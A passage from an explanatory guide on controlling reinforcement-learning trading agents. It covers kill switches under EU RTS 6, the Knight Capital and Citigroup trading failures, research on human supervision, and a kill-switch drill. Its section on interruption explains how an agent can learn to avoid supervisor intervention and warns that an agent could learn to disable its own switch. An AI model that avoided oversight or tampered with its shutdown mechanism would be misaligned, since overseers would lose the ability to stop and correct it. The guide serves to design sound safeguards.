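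| Raise limits | The gateway applies a looser threshold | The owner, after a review by the risk manager | At any speed, but only while the agent is stopped |
| Pause | The gateway rejects orders that add risk but lets the agent reduce positions | Anyone who monitors the agent | Losses build over minutes or hours |
| Stop | The kill switch cancels open orders and blocks new ones | Anyone who monitors the agent, and automatic triggers | At any speed, but code must act first if the agent trades every second |

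If a trader needs two minutes to check an order, approving 50 orders a day takes an hour and 40 minutes. Approving 500 would take almost 17 hours, so the trader would soon stop reading them.

A kill switch that only a person can use is too slow for a fast agent. Suppose a fault makes an agent send ten $5,000 buy orders per second. EU rules allow five seconds for an alert to appear, and the person on duty takes another minute to understand it and act. By then the agent has bought $3.25 million of shares. If the owner can tolerate only $500,000 of unwanted positions, the gateway has to stop the agent automatically within ten seconds.

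### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Without that information, a firm with ten agents would have to cancel the orders of all ten to stop a faulty one.

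ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) says a firm can use a combination of switches and procedures as its kill switch, as long as one decision can immediately withdraw all orders or any subset of them. Compliance staff must at all times have access to the switch or be able to reach someone who does. If the agent comes from a vendor, ESMA's 2026 briefing adds that the contract should let the firm suspend the agent without the vendor's consent.

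Article 12 covers only cancellation, and an agent that is still running can replace a cancelled order within milliseconds. A working kill switch therefore blocks new orders at the gateway first, then cancels the open ones and waits for each venue to confirm. Some orders will fill before their cancellations arrive, so the firm must check its positions against the broker's records before doing anything else.

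Article 14 requires arrangements for shutting down the algorithm, a policy on using the kill switch, and another way to manage outstanding orders and positions. The firm must test these arrangements every year, and a shutdown must not create disorderly trading.

### Freeze, hedge or sell

RTS 6 leaves the firm to decide whether to freeze, hedge or sell the positions the agent already holds. Selling at once is sometimes the worst choice.

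Suppose a faulty agent buys 80,000 shares of a thinly traded company and drives the price from $50 to $55, paying $52.50 on average. After someone stops the agent, the price returns to $50. Selling everything at once would push the price down to $45, for an average of $47.50 and a total loss of $400,000. Selling gradually through the day at an average of $49.50 would lose $240,000. The market would have to fall steadily by about 8% before the close to cancel that saving.

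The firm can reduce this danger by selling $4 million of share-index futures immediately and buying them back as it sells the shares. This hedge offsets most of the loss from a general market fall, but not losses from bad news about the company.

Selling at once makes more sense than freezing if the shares trade heavily or a lender is about to liquidate the account. Freezing suits an agent that hedges options, because selling its shares would leave the options unhedged. The firm should choose a default for each agent before launch, since the person who presses the switch may have no time to decide.

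### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, about 45 minutes of faulty trading cost the US broker Knight Capital over $460 million, or more than $10 million a minute. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the loss to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones. A technician had failed to copy new software to one of the program's eight servers, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A setting in the new orders activated the old code, which no longer registered when an order was complete and so kept sending more orders.

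Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with an unwanted $3.5 billion of shares and $3.15 billion of short positions. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%.

Starting an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named the faulty program and the error. Nobody had designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a limit of $2 million, but no code connected that limit to the orders, and the positions grew to more than 3,000 times the limit.

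Senior staff at Knight noticed the positions building up when the market opened. Their monitoring screen raised no alarms, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for this, so its technicians looked for the cause while the program kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too. The SEC concluded that the technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

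Knight automatically shut down some of one trading group's strategies when they passed their loss limits, but it had no such control on the program that failed.

### Citigroup's basket error

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader entered 58 million as the number of index units instead of the value. This created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. A data feed was down, so the one field the trader checked showed −58,000,000, which looked right.

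The system then displayed 711 warnings in a single window, with only the first 18 visible. The warning about the basket's total value gave no figure because of the missing data. The trader overrode all the soft warnings without scrolling down, then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation that did show the total, about $196 billion.

| What happened to the basket | Value |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped it | $248 billion |
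| The trading system rejected it on arrival | $7 billion |
| Other controls suspended it during trading | $163 billion |
| It could still have traded when the trader cancelled | $24.6 billion |
| Citigroup sold it | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks stopped the 58 orders that exceeded $2 billion or 200 million shares and let the other 291 through. The $2 billion limit per order was 34 times the value of the whole basket the trader had intended to sell. No hard block applied to the basket's total value, although Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. Another control suspended orders after large price moves. Citigroup had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% when the pandemic began and had not reviewed it since.

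People missed the error too. The team that normally watched these trades was on leave, and its replacements did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the UK's banking supervisor, reports that a second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team did not email a warning until about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket.

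The trader noticed the problem at 09:07, 11 minutes after placing the order, because a risk screen showed a large short position where there should have been a long one. The cancellation took several attempts and went through at 09:10:30. Citigroup lost $48 million.

Neither case involved RL, but an RL agent needs the same safeguards around the trading program. Limits must block orders automatically and apply to totals, and alerts must reach someone who can act. Diagnosis would be even harder with an RL agent, because a strange trade may be a fault or a strategy, and there may be no faulty line of code to find. Staff should therefore stop the agent when its positions exceed a set size and look for the cause afterwards.

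### How well people supervise machines

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's suggestions and overlook what it fails to flag. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Students with a usually reliable computer aid caught 59% of the events it missed, while students without the aid caught 97% of them. A supervisor who relies on an agent's alarms may similarly stop checking its positions.

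Frequent alarms cause a different problem, alarm fatigue, in which people dismiss warnings without reading them. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies of hospital prescribing software and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. People get into the habit of dismissing alerts because many of those overrides are correct.

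People also abandon good models after seeing them fail. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human. A trading agent makes visible errors every day, so its supervisors are especially prone to this reaction.

Human judgment can improve a model's forecasts. In *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four supply-chain companies and found that staff adjustments improved average accuracy at three of them. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. One plausible reason is that staff made large changes when they had important information that the model lacked.

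None of these studies involved trading agents, so they indicate which mistakes to expect but not how often supervisors will make them.

### When people should override the agent

The best argument for human override is that people can learn things the agent cannot observe. A data vendor may call to say that yesterday's prices were wrong, or an exchange may announce that it will cancel the morning's trades. At Citigroup, a person discovered the error while $24.6 billion of orders could still execute.

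Pausing is also cheap. With a Sharpe ratio of 1, the $10 million account earns an average of about $4,000 per trading day, while a one-day pause with even a 1% chance of preventing a $1.5 million loss saves an average of $15,000.

However, losses tempt supervisors to pause an agent often, which is expensive. Under the Brownian model, a sound agent with a Sharpe ratio of 1 falls 5% below its high about every four months on average. A supervisor who stops the agent for a month each time will keep it out of the market for about a fifth of the year. Supervisors may also let a failing agent continue in the hope of winning the money back. A rule fixed in advance removes both temptations, and code can apply it within milliseconds.

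Loss limits and human override work best together if people can stop the agent earlier than the rules require but never later. Supervisors should be free to pause the agent first and explain afterwards, but the explanation should name information that the agent lacked. "It has lost money" is a poor reason, because the drawdown limit already accounts for losses. During each pause, the firm can let a copy of the agent continue with simulated trades and compare the results, which will gradually show whether the overrides help.

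Nobody on the trading desk should be able to raise a limit during a loss. RTS 6 lets a firm submit a blocked order only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk-management function verifies it and a designated person authorises it. The owner of the money should make the final decision on raising the drawdown limit, after the risk manager's review and while the agent is stopped. If the owner raises the limit from 15% to 20% and the agent resumes at full size, an agent with a Sharpe ratio of 1 has a 36% chance of reaching the new limit before regaining its high, and an agent with no edge has a 75% chance. Waiting a day before deciding costs little. Anyone who monitors the agent should be able to lower a limit immediately.

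### What interruption does to learning

Stopping an agent can also change what it learns. A policy that is frozen during trading doesn't learn from an interruption when it happens, but the developer may later retrain it on records that include the interruption.

Suppose an agent can choose between two trades. The riskier one leads to a volatile market in which holding the position would earn $40,000, but supervisors step in half the time and sell at a loss of $20,000. The safer trade earns $25,000, and nobody interrupts it. Sarsa, a standard RL algorithm, estimates the value of a choice from what the agent actually does next. It values the riskier trade at $10,000, the average of $40,000 and −$20,000, so the agent learns to prefer the safer trade and avoid intervention by the supervisors.

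Q-learning values a choice by the best action available next, even if an interruption prevents that action, so it still values the riskier trade at $40,000. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proves that, under certain conditions, Q-learning eventually learns the same policy it would have learned without interruptions. Ordinary Sarsa does not, but it does when modified to learn from the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption.

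The proof for Q-learning assumes that there are finitely many situations and actions, and that the agent can get from any situation to any other. The agent must keep trying every action in every situation, while gradually choosing its best-known action more often. Interruptions can become more frequent over time, but not so quickly that they prevent this exploration. The learning steps must also shrink at a suitable rate.

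Real trading agents rarely meet these conditions. Most use neural networks and continuous market data, and a hard stop at a 15% drawdown prevents any exploration beyond it. The proof also doesn't cover PPO, the algorithm in several of the trading experiments described earlier, because PPO learns from the rewards its actions actually produced. Replaying the interrupted periods in a simulator with the agent's own proposed trades is better than deleting them from the training data. Supervisors usually step in when markets are bad, so the remaining data would understate the risk.

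Being unbiased by interruptions also has a drawback. In the example, Q-learning keeps choosing a trade that earns the owner only $10,000 on average under supervision. If supervisors repeatedly interrupt the same kind of trade, the owner should turn their objection into a fixed limit and train the agent with it. The agent should plan around that limit, which always applies, but not around whether a supervisor is watching.

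The agent must also be unable to alter the switch, because an agent that earns more reward when nobody stops it could learn to disable the switch.

### What US regulators and traders say

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, has begun to address AI agents. *GenAI*, part of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, lists the risks of agents acting without human approval or beyond their authority. It also warns that a badly designed reward function could lead an agent to harm investors, firms or markets, a risk that applies directly to RL. Firms may wish to consider where to require human review, how to track agents' actions and how to restrict them.

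*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post by FINRA executive Greg Ruppert, describes conversations with brokers about their use of agents. Firms are beginning to explore agents that devise trading strategies and execute trades, with varying levels of human oversight. Ruppert stresses that the post creates no new legal requirements and that existing rules still apply. Neither document specifies which orders need a person's approval or how quickly a firm must be able to stop an agent, so each firm has to decide for itself.

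Firms still seem cautious about giving up control. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) covers a November survey in which nearly half of the firms had generative AI in production. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reports that traders expect to stay in work for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, though they have an obvious interest in that forecast.

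### A drill for the kill switch

The firm should test the switch before launch, after any change to it, and at least once a year. The PRA found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time and never followed a trade through all of them. A useful drill covers the whole path from the agent to the exchange and back, in a copy of the live system:

1. Replace the agent with a program that keeps sending ten $5,000 buy orders per second after it has reached its target. Don't tell the person on duty when this will happen.
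2. Record the times of the first wrong order, the automatic block, the alert, the person's decision and the last confirmed cancellation.
3. Leave the faulty program running after the stop, and check that the gateway rejects every new order.
4. Let one order fill while its cancellation is on the way, and check that the firm's records match the simulated broker's.
5. Ask the person on duty to follow the written default for freezing, hedging or selling the position, and to place the first trade if it requires one.
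6. Try to restart the agent with only one person's approval. The system should refuse.
7. Repeat the drill with the usual supervisor on leave, and again with twice the highest message volume of the past six months. Then disable the switch itself, so that the person has to phone the broker.

After these runs, the firm should place one small live order far from the market price and cancel it with the real switch.

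In this drill, the alert should appear within five seconds, the automatic block should act within ten, and the person should respond within a minute. The Citigroup trader took about three and a half minutes to cancel after noticing the problem. Without an automatic block, the faulty program would buy another $10.5 million of shares in that time, which is more than the account is worth.
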